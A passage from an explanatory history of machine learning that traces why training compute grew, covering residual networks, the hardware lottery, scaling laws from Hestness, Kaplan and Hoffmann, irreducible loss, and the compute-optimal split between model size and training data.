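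Deep networks were also hard to train because of vanishing gradients. The backward pass multiplies the gradient at each layer by the weights and by the slope of the activation function. Many early networks used an S-shaped activation function whose slope never exceeds 0.25. After eight layers, the slopes alone shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 4⁸, or about 65,000, so the first layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. From 2006, researchers got around this by training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before training the whole network.

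Rectified units offered a simpler solution. They replace negative results with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A unit with a positive result therefore has a slope of 1 and does not shrink the gradient. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep networks of these units could reach their best performance without layer-by-layer pretraining if they had a large labelled dataset. AlexNet used rectified units.

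The results of Cireşan and colleagues suggest that slow chips were a bigger obstacle than vanishing gradients, at least for small images. The researchers trained a network with nine hidden layers without using rectified units or preparing the layers separately. It misread 44 digits, fewer than their networks with two or three hidden layers, but a network with four hidden layers and a quarter fewer weights misread only 41.

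### Residual connections and greater depth

Depth caused problems besides vanishing gradients. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two ordinary convolutional networks on ImageNet, with 18 and 34 layers. The deeper network needed twice as much arithmetic per image, but its first guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the shallower one. It also made more errors on the images it had trained on, so overfitting could not explain the result.

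In principle, the deeper network should never be worse, because it could copy the smaller network's 18 layers and use its other 16 to pass the result on unchanged. Training failed to find such a solution. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because they had rescaled the numbers at each layer and checked that the gradients kept a healthy size.

Their remedy was to add the input of every few layers to the output of those layers:

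output = F(input) + input

Here F is what the layers compute. If the best result is to leave the input unchanged, training only has to push the layers' weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input exactly. Adding the input takes almost no arithmetic and no extra parameters. With these residual connections, going from 18 layers to 34 cut the error rate from 27.9% to 25.0%, whereas the same doubling of arithmetic had made the ordinary network slightly worse.

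He and colleagues went on to train a network with 152 layers. It takes 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, about six times as many as their 18-layer network and 15 times as many as AlexNet. They trained for up to 600,000 updates with 256 images each, so a full run would have taken:

11.3 billion × 2 FLOP × 3 × 600,000 × 256 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 20 times as much as AlexNet. A combination of residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57% when allowed five guesses per image.

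However, more layers don't always mean more compute. VGG-19, a 19-layer network from the year before, takes 19.6 billion multiply-adds per image because its layers are much wider. Residual connections let designers improve results by using more compute for depth, but networks' compute needs were already growing for other reasons.

### Whether deep learning took off in 2010 or 2012

Sevilla and colleagues date the start of the deep learning era to 2010, rather than to AlexNet's victory in 2012 as many histories do, because earlier systems already had the features that people associate with AlexNet. Some were at least as large, including Raina and colleagues' 100-million-parameter network, and Cireşan and colleagues had trained networks about as deep. Researchers had used GPUs for neural networks since 2005. Deep networks had already beaten other methods on handwritten digits, traffic signs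 and a test of language modelling.

Researchers held a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition in 2009, and in 2012 four leading speech laboratories jointly published their view that deep networks would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field changed their minds about deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before that year's ImageNet contest.

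Training compute grew at almost the same rate whether the trend starts in 2010 or 2012, doubling every 5.6 months from 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2012. The two calculations share 91 systems, and the earlier start adds only seven. Those seven give some support to 2010. The new trend line begins about five times above the end of the old one if the break comes at the start of 2010, but about thirty times above it if the break comes at the start of 2012, which suggests that compute had begun to grow faster before AlexNet. Seven systems are too few to settle the question, though. The case for 2012 rests more on adoption, since most of computer vision switched to deep networks only after AlexNet won.

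### The hardware lottery

Hooker says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep networks are Hooker's main example. They lost out for decades because CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication, then succeeded after researchers reused chips designed for graphics (GPUs), which Hooker calls "a hardware fluke". In 2012, a Google network learned to recognise cats using 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, by Hooker's count, another system did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

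The same comparison can support the opposite view, because the version without GPUs came first and worked. Dean describes the system behind it, which Google built in 2011 and 2012 to train very large networks on many ordinary computers at once. By mid-2012, it had produced much better results in speech recognition and image classification. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, the 2013 paper in Hooker's comparison, treats large clusters and GPUs as alternative ways to get more computing power, each with its own engineering problems. Without GPUs, deep networks would probably still have succeeded at companies with large data centres, but later and at much greater cost, and few universities could have taken part.

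GPUs also sped up some competing methods. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues rejected support vector machines as unsuitable for GPUs, but by 2008 another group had trained them on the chips. Raina and colleagues used GPUs to speed up sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few learned patterns, by a factor of 5 to 15. Neural networks may have gained more from GPUs than these methods did.

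Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The ImageNet contest compared methods on the chips that existed, so AlexNet's margin doesn't show how other methods would have done on chips designed for them. Nobody knows how well decision trees would perform today if manufacturers had spent 20 years designing chips for them.

Deep networks first succeeded on chips made for another purpose, but since about 2013 they have depended less on such luck, because their success has paid for chips designed for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on research in the era of large language models, replies to Hooker that researchers can also direct hardware design. Google did this after estimating that a better speech recogniser, based on a deep network, could force it to double the number of computers in its data centres. It designed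 a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, around a block of 65,536 small multipliers for matrix multiplication. According to Dean, the chip ran trained networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and CPUs of its time.

Hooker worries that this makes it harder for other ideas to compete. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which might crowd out other ways of generating text because manufacturers optimise chips for them.

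The hardware lottery can help explain why researchers chose neural networks, but not why they kept making them larger. Faster chips speed up any calculation, but they lead to bigger training runs only if the extra compute improves the results. AlexNet's developers reported that their results had improved each time they enlarged the network and trained it for longer.

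## Why larger networks kept improving with more compute

A method creates lasting demand for compute only if extra compute keeps improving its results. More arithmetic doesn't improve the estate agent's formula once its two parameters have settled. The leading methods of the 2000s had many more parameters, but they were also limited in how much they could gain from extra compute.

### Object detectors that levelled off

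Before deep networks, many programs found objects in photographs by sliding a template across the image. The template scored each patch by its hand-designed edge features, using weights set by a support vector machine. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) tested whether such detectors would keep improving with more examples. They collected 50,772 photographs, 11 times as many as in the standard training set, covering 11 kinds of object, including buses, cats and sofas. They also gave the detectors more templates, to cover different viewpoints and varieties of each object.

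Accuracy levelled off at about ten templates per kind of object and a hundred examples per template. With off-the-shelf software, accuracy sometimes fell as the data grew, so the team had to retune the software for each amount of data.

The hand-designed features were only partly responsible for the plateau, since detectors that assembled templates from shared, movable parts did much better with the same features. The standard version of these detectors also levelled off, however. Zhu and colleagues expected the largest future gains to come from better representations of images and from learning algorithms that could use large datasets efficiently.

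At least one older detector, which trained a separate support vector machine for every example object, kept improving as its training set grew. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports that the detector's recall, the share of objects it found, rose by more than 20% with no sign of levelling off. But it was still less accurate than the part-based detector, which had improved only modestly.

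### The rising cost of kernel methods

Support vector machines often use a kernel, a formula that measures how similar two examples are. The basic method compares every training example with every other one, producing a table whose size is the square of the number of examples. *On the Complexity of Learning with Kernels* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Shamir, 2014) describes this table as a well-recognised limitation. For AlexNet's 1.2 million training images, the table would have 1.44 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 5.8 terabytes, nearly a thousand times the memory of AlexNet's two graphics cards.

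Training time grows at least as steeply. *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) puts the growth for a standard support vector machine between the square and the cube of the number of examples. Ten times the data would therefore take 100 to 1,000 times as long, while one pass through the data with a neural network of fixed size would take ten times as long. Such a method could in principle use enormous amounts of compute, but this steep growth kept most training sets small.

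In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, Lu, May and colleagues (2014) replaced the table with an approximation, so the computation required grew in proportion to the number of examples. They multiplied each example by random weights, applied a cosine to the results, and trained a simple classifier on the tens of thousands of resulting numbers. Their models had up to hundreds of millions of parameters, were trained on up to 10 million examples, and matched well-tuned deep networks on tests of image and speech recognition.

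This result weakens the claim that only deep networks could use large amounts of compute well. But it came two years after AlexNet, when much of the field had already switched to deep networks. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that for some problems, none of the main types of approximation in use saves a meaningful amount of computation.

### Two trillion words with little arithmetic

A language model from Google kept improving with more data even though it did not use a neural network, which makes it the hardest case for an explanation based on deep networks. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained it on up to two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 processed 13 years later. It helped a translation program choose the most natural-sounding English sentence.

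The model counted word sequences, like other language software of the time. If "the red" appears 1,000 times in the training text and "the red wheelbarrow" appears 20 times, "wheelbarrow" gets a score of 0.02 after "the red". If a sequence never appears in the text, the model looks up a shorter one and multiplies its score by a penalty. According to a 2008 patent application by Brants and colleagues, the program can compute these scores directly from the counts, without turning them into proper probabilities. This made it easier to divide the work among many machines.

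The largest version stored up to 300 billion word sequences, more than GPT-3 has parameters. But each new token changes only a few counts, one for each length of sequence that ends with it. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the larger of its two 2007 models is about 700,000 FLOP per token. This figure probably overstates the arithmetic, since processors that count words spend much of their time moving and sorting data. Training GPT-3 took about a trillion FLOP per token (6 × 175 billion), 1.5 million times as many.

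The counting model did keep improving. *First Tragedy, then Parse* describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed that translation quality rose by a similar amount each time the text doubled. Researchers could therefore have kept using more compute, but only by finding more text. After 2007, each further step required either doubling the hardware or waiting until hardware cost half as much. Well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere. By 2013, an academic group with modest hardware had won a leading contest for translation into English.

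Designers can also make a neural network use more compute by enlarging it, so that it does more arithmetic on every token of the same text. They can enlarge a counting model by having it store longer sequences, but most long sequences never occur twice. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a counting model with a trillion tokens of text and no limit on sequence length. This model can improve the predictions of neural language models when used as a supplement to them.

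### Learning curves in four fields

For neural networks, the most systematic early evidence came from the Chinese company Baidu. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field, the researchers split a large dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

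In every field, the error followed a power law over most of the range:

error = a × (amount of data)^(−b)

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data lowers the error by the same percentage, which depends on the exponent b. For translation, b is 0.128, and 10^(−0.128) is 0.745, so ten times the data lowers the error by about 25%. The other rows use the same calculation, and the last column gives 2^(1/b).

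| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.128 | 25% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Labelling photographs | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

The last column extends the curves beyond the data in some rows, because the portions covered only two to three orders of magnitude. The largest networks tended to do slightly worse than the trend. Hestness and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training them, and better settings closed much of the gap.

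A network of fixed size did level off, much like the object detectors. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend well beyond that. Larger networks could use more recordings before levelling off, whereas adding templates to the detectors had soon stopped helping.

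More data therefore requires a larger network, so compute grows faster than the amount of data. For predicting words, the best network size grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.69. With ten times the data, the best network had about 4.9 times as many parameters, and training it took about 49 times the compute if the number of passes through the data stayed the same. Together, the extra data and larger network reduced the loss by 14%.

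Different network designs moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, as did two-layer and four-layer versions of one of them. A better design gives a one-time gain, and further progress then requires more data and compute.

For five years, image-recognition networks grew larger and chips became more powerful, but researchers kept training on ImageNet's roughly one million images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used a Google collection of 300 million images. A program had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. The researchers trained a 101-layer residual network on the collection, then adapted it to other tasks. On a standard test of finding objects, it scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for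 the same network trained on ImageNet.

Scores rose by roughly equal steps as the training set grew from 10 million to 30, 100 and 300 million images. Training on more images also took more compute, because every network made four passes through its images. Longer training on the same images helped too, raising the score on a similar test from 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the full collection to 36.8 after four. Larger networks gained more from the extra images, about 3 points with 152 layers compared with 1.9 with 50.

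Sun and colleagues call the gains from exponential increases in data "modest." They also think their results understate the benefit, because they based their training settings on experience with a million images. A fuller search for settings would have taken a lot of computing time, since four passes through the collection took two months on 50 GPUs.

### A formula for the loss of language models

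Kaplan and colleagues extended this work to transformers in 2020 and measured the effect of compute directly. They trained language models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss in their formulas is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, and one that always gives it 13.5% has a loss of about 2.0.

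Kaplan and colleagues found a power law for each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back.

| Quantity | Range tested | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training text | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided well between size and data | about eight orders of magnitude | 0.050 | 11% |

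The formula for compute is:

loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / training compute in FLOP)^0.050

For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 17%.

A language model's loss depends much more on its total number of parameters than on its depth or overall shape. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size, and only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions deviated much from the trend. The type of network matters more than its shape. The LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as a transformer did but fell behind on later ones.

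With an exponent of 0.050, the loss falls steadily, but each reduction takes a large increase in compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The table starts from a loss of 3.0.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 11% |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 21% |
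| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 29% |
| 1 million times | 1.50 | 50% |

Compute must therefore grow exponentially for the loss to fall by the same percentage every year. If compute doubles every six months, as it has since about 2010, the formula predicts that the loss will fall 6.7% a year and halve in ten years. Before 2010, compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, the loss would fall 2% a year and take about 34 years to halve. The formula assumes that only the scale changes, so better methods can make the loss fall faster.

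The low exponent partly explains the high demand for compute. If the exponent were 0.5, four times the compute would halve the loss, and developers could reach the same results with far smaller training runs. Language models need so much compute because they improve slowly and keep improving over a very wide range of compute.

The trend held beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues measured. GPT-3's developers reported that it continued in their models over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, and the prediction was highly accurate. However, OpenAI chose which result to publish, and the test covers only models built with the same methods.

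Published tests of the formula on larger models are scarce. OpenAI's record of its own pretraining loss, released in November 2026, shows no levelling off. The loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though better methods can also have that effect. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) still describes these scaling laws as a key reason large language models are large.

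### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable, so more compute cannot bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, even though the simple formula implies that it could. If a document records fair coin tosses, even a perfect model can give each result a probability of only 50%, so its average loss on those tokens cannot be lower than −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Ordinary text contains many similarly unpredictable choices, such as the name a novelist gives a new character. The loss that remains because of this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. In tasks with labels, wrong labels add to it.

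A more realistic formula therefore includes a floor:

loss = floor + a × (training compute)^(−b)

OpenAI used a formula of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss. Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor because their models showed no sign of approaching it, but they knew the trends had to flatten eventually. They also found a conflict between their own formulas. They recommended increasing the training text so slowly as compute grew that, beyond roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, where both formulas gave a loss of about 1.7, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than was possible under the data formula. The compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

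Kaplan and colleagues suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the lowest possible loss on their text. Developers have since trained models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but they also changed how they train them. Chinchilla's developers increased data about as fast as parameters, which largely removes the conflict.

If the loss in the worked example above had a floor of 1.7, no amount of compute could bring it from 3.0 down to 1.5, so the million-fold figure describes the slope of the measured curve and is not a forecast. Improvements also look larger when measured against that floor. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 is only 5% of the total loss, but it is a third of the 0.3 that a model could still remove.

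### Why the curves are power laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws. Researchers have since proposed many explanations, and most of them start from the data.

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law called Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Suppose the patterns in text, from basic grammar to obscure facts, also follow a power law, with the k-th most common pattern having a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.1. A model that has learned the n most common patterns still makes errors on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^0.1. Learning ten times as many patterns therefore removes about 21% of the remaining error. If larger networks learn proportionally more patterns, the loss follows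 a power law in the number of parameters. Larger networks then keep improving because there are always more patterns to learn, but each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by a smaller absolute amount because the added patterns are rarer.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) calls explanations of this general kind the mainstream view. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law in several steps. These include Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length, and Hilberg's hypothesis, which proposes a similar rule for the amount of information in the text. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the derivation does not explain why the information in language grows this way.

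A stronger test is to predict the exponent before training any models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for models limited by the amount of training data. They measured how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They calculated exponents from these two measurements alone, and the results closely matched the exponents of models they trained. This is good evidence that the exponent depends on the data, but the two datasets, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles, were small by current standards.

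The rival view is that the network itself can produce a power law, even if the data contain none. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* attributes this to the softmax, a function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. To give one option a probability close to 1, the network has to make that option's score much larger than the others. As the probability gets closer to 1, the gradients shrink and learning slows. In this account, the loss falls as about the inverse cube root of the amount of data, and the paper reports exponents close to one third in language models.

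An exponent of a third could be compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' much smaller 0.095 if it applies only to the removable loss, the part above the floor. With a floor of 1.7 and a loss of 2.0, ten times the data would cut the removable loss from 0.3 to 0.14, but the total loss would fall by only 8%.

The dispute matters for predicting how much compute future progress will need. If the exponent comes from the data, developers might make the curve steeper by choosing different data. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that the exponents are fixed and that changes to data or network design affect only the multiplying constants. Better methods would then lower the curve, but the same proportional improvement would still require the same multiple of compute. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs full verification.

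The power law may also be only an approximation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that scaling laws lack the long record of precise experiments behind physical laws, and that their mathematical form may partly reflect how researchers fit the curves. Several formulas can match the same measurements but predict different results at larger scales. The evidence that larger networks kept improving is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they did, or for any forecast of how long the improvement will continue.

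### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader version of this argument. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they improve their programs by adding human knowledge. Soon after a typical project ends, much more becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it does better.

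In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves. Machine translation followed a similar course. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse*, researchers often improved small systems by adding knowledge of grammar, but Google's large system still consisted of a table of phrases when neural networks replaced it.

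The chess program shows that a method can benefit from huge amounts of compute without being a deep network. Sutton's argument therefore explains why researchers came to favour compute-heavy methods, and deep networks are the example that works across images, speech and text. It does not explain how fast training compute has grown since 2010. Cheaper computation alone would have let training compute double about every 20 months, so the rest of the growth had to come from larger budgets or longer runs.

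The lesson also has limits. *First Tragedy, then Parse* accepts it where data are plentiful, but points out that most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have too little text for this approach. Zhu and colleagues show that more data and compute do little for a method that cannot use them, so researchers first had to develop networks whose results kept improving with size.

### Whether the returns justify the cost

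Someone could accept all these measurements and still conclude that the returns are too poor. At an exponent of 0.050, each further 11% fall in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. After a record training run, a developer would need another nine times that run's compute to get an improvement that looks small on a graph.

In the early years, large technology companies could afford to scale up training because it had started with so little compute. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards in under a week, so a run a thousand times larger would have needed 2,000 such cards for the same time, if they could share the work perfectly. Those companies could pay for that, but each further tenfold increase is harder to afford.

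The main reply is that loss is a poor measure of what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide large changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. GPT-3 provided evidence for this conjecture a few months later. Its largest version used about 13 times as much training compute as the next largest, enough to lower the loss by about 12% according to the formula for compute. Given a few worked examples, the largest version solved about 80% of three-digit additions, while the next largest solved fewer than 10%.

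Part of that jump comes from counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each of three digits right 45% of the time solves 9% of the problems, while one that gets each right 93% of the time solves 80%. Accuracy per digit can therefore improve much more gradually than the score. But a sum with one wrong digit is of little use, so for many tasks the all-or-nothing score is closer to what users will pay for.

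## What grew: parameters, training data and reinforcement learning

From 2010 until about 2017, larger models accounted for only roughly a quarter to a third of the doublings in training compute. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey of 139 systems, estimated that model size doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018. Training compute doubled about every six months after 2010. The rest of the growth must have come from training on more examples, going through them more often, or doing more arithmetic with each parameter, as convolutional networks do. This split is rough because the two trends come from different sets of systems.

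### Parameter counts

Language models then began to grow much faster. The survey gives two estimates of their doubling time from 2016–2018 onwards, four to eight months and three to five months, both made by eye from a graph. A 2022 follow-up, Epoch AI's *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, fitted trend lines instead. Among 102 models with up to 20 billion parameters, size doubled every 8.0 months after about 2018, with an interval of 7.0 to 9.8 months. From 2020, a separate group of models with more than 70 billion parameters appeared, most of them for language, and very few models had between 20 and 70 billion.

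| Model | Year | Parameters | Multiple of the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 25 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 117 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| MT-NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA | 2022 | 530 billion | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion active | 1.3 |
| Leading closed models | 2025–2026 | mostly unpublished | – |

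Most of the increase came in one jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took OpenAI about 15 months. Growth in size then slowed, and DeepSeek-V3 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3. Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI* reports that parameter counts have roughly doubled every year since 2010, averaged over the slow and fast periods.

The 2021 survey found no jump in model size in any field in 2011 and 2012, when deep networks took over. Sevilla and his co-authors read this as weak evidence that deep learning continued an existing trend until it overtook other methods. But parameter counts are a poor guide to compute for the image networks of those years, because convolutional layers reuse their weights. Compute could therefore jump without a jump in model size. Parameter count is also a poor guide for the largest system in the survey, a Facebook program for recommending content. Most of its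 12 trillion parameters are in tables where the computer only looks up values.

### Processing a whole passage at once

The survey left open why language models suddenly grew. Researchers might simply have noticed the advantages of size, or a new design, the transformer, might have made size more useful. The transformer did remove one practical limit. Most earlier neural language models were recurrent, meaning they read a text one token at a time and carried a summary forward. Each token's calculation could not start until the previous one was finished, so a passage of 1,024 tokens took 1,024 steps in a row, however many cores the chip had.

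Researchers at Google introduced the transformer for translation in 2017. Each of its layers processes all the tokens in a passage at once, using attention to bring in information from other tokens. The layers still have to run one after another, but the largest version of GPT-2 has only 48 of them. The tokens can be processed together during training because the whole passage already exists. The program hides later tokens from each position, and the network predicts the next token at all 1,024 positions in a single forward pass. When generating new text, a trained model still has to produce one token at a time.

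Recurrent networks could also use parallel chips, by processing many passages side by side, but only so many passages can usefully go into one batch. Kaplan and colleagues put the ideal batch for their largest models at one to two million tokens by the end of training. If a batch of a million tokens is divided into passages of 1,024, a recurrent network can process about 1,000 tokens at once, one from each passage, while a transformer can process all million.

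Updates to a model's parameters have to run in sequence, so they could have become another bottleneck. But Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a billion times as much compute is best used on a model 3.7 million times as large, with batches about 145 times as large and less than twice as many updates. Chinchilla's training took over a million times as much compute as AlexNet's. Its batches held 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later, which implies between 470,000 and 930,000 updates, compared with about 840,000 for AlexNet. Developers could therefore make training runs vastly larger by adding chips, without the runs taking proportionally longer.

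### Learning from unlabelled text

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. A language model doesn't need labels, because the next token in a text is the right answer. Kaplan and colleagues kept Reddit links with a score of at least three from other users, which gave them 20.3 million documents with 23 billion tokens. Nearly every token is an answer the model can learn from, so the collection contains about 19,000 times as many answers as AlexNet's training set.

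Google's word-counting model of 2007 learned from two trillion unlabelled tokens with little arithmetic, so unlabelled text alone did not create the demand for compute. Text became a reason to train large networks once they could apply what they had learned more widely. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia as well. The loss on books and Wikipedia was higher than the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. GPT-3 could also do arithmetic and translation when given only a few examples. A company could then put much of its budget into one general model instead of training a separate small one for each task, which probably helped make the largest training runs so large.

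The supply of training text is large, but some sources are much smaller than others. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on a collection of web pages, books, news and code. The shares it published imply that the collection held about 2.3 trillion tokens, only about 4 billion of them from Wikipedia. DeepMind trained the model on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but on only about a fifth of the news articles.

### Dividing a compute budget

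Once text was plentiful, developers had to decide how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training text. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling a model's size halves the text it can be trained on with the same compute. A model that is too large is trained on too little text to make use of its size, while one that is too small cannot learn much from the extra text.

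Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In their fits, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. The developers of GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG trained each model on roughly 300 billion tokens, although the largest was about three times the size of the smallest. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each as about the square root of compute.

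| Increase in compute | Kaplan: size | Kaplan: text | Hoffmann: size | Hoffmann: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. In the most direct analysis, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the loss fell as the models got larger, then rose because the largest models were trained on too little text. The model size with the lowest loss grew as compute to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, and a repeat of the first analysis on computer code gave 0.53.

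"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also compared the two rules directly, with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the paper's own rule gave 2.86 billion. When models close to each size were trained, the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model. They could estimate how well a model did with less text from its loss partway through a run, but the learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than a run planned to be that short would have reached. Their measurements therefore understated what models could achieve with modest amounts of text, which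 distorted the comparison between size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the choice of schedule made little difference, but they had tested this only on models trained almost until they stopped improving. Most of their models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best split between size and data shifts slightly towards data as budgets grow.

### The formula behind 20 tokens per parameter

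In their third analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the effects of size and text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited amount of text. The table applies the formula to four models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss due to size | Loss due to text | Total loss |
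|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

By this formula, MT-NLG gained almost nothing over Gopher from having nearly twice as many parameters. Both models were already large enough that their limited size added little to the loss, while their limited training text added about five times as much.

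The formula also shows why a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can be best at every scale. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger leaves about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by about 0.34% and raises the text term by about 0.28%, and at the best split the two changes cancel out. If A and B are the numbers on top of the two fractions and both exponents equal the same number α, then the changes cancel when:

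tokens / parameters = (B / A)^(1/α)

The compute budget does not appear in this expression, so the ratio is the same for any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.35 and calculates that B must be 2.85 times A to give the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, since 2.85^(1/0.35) is about 20.

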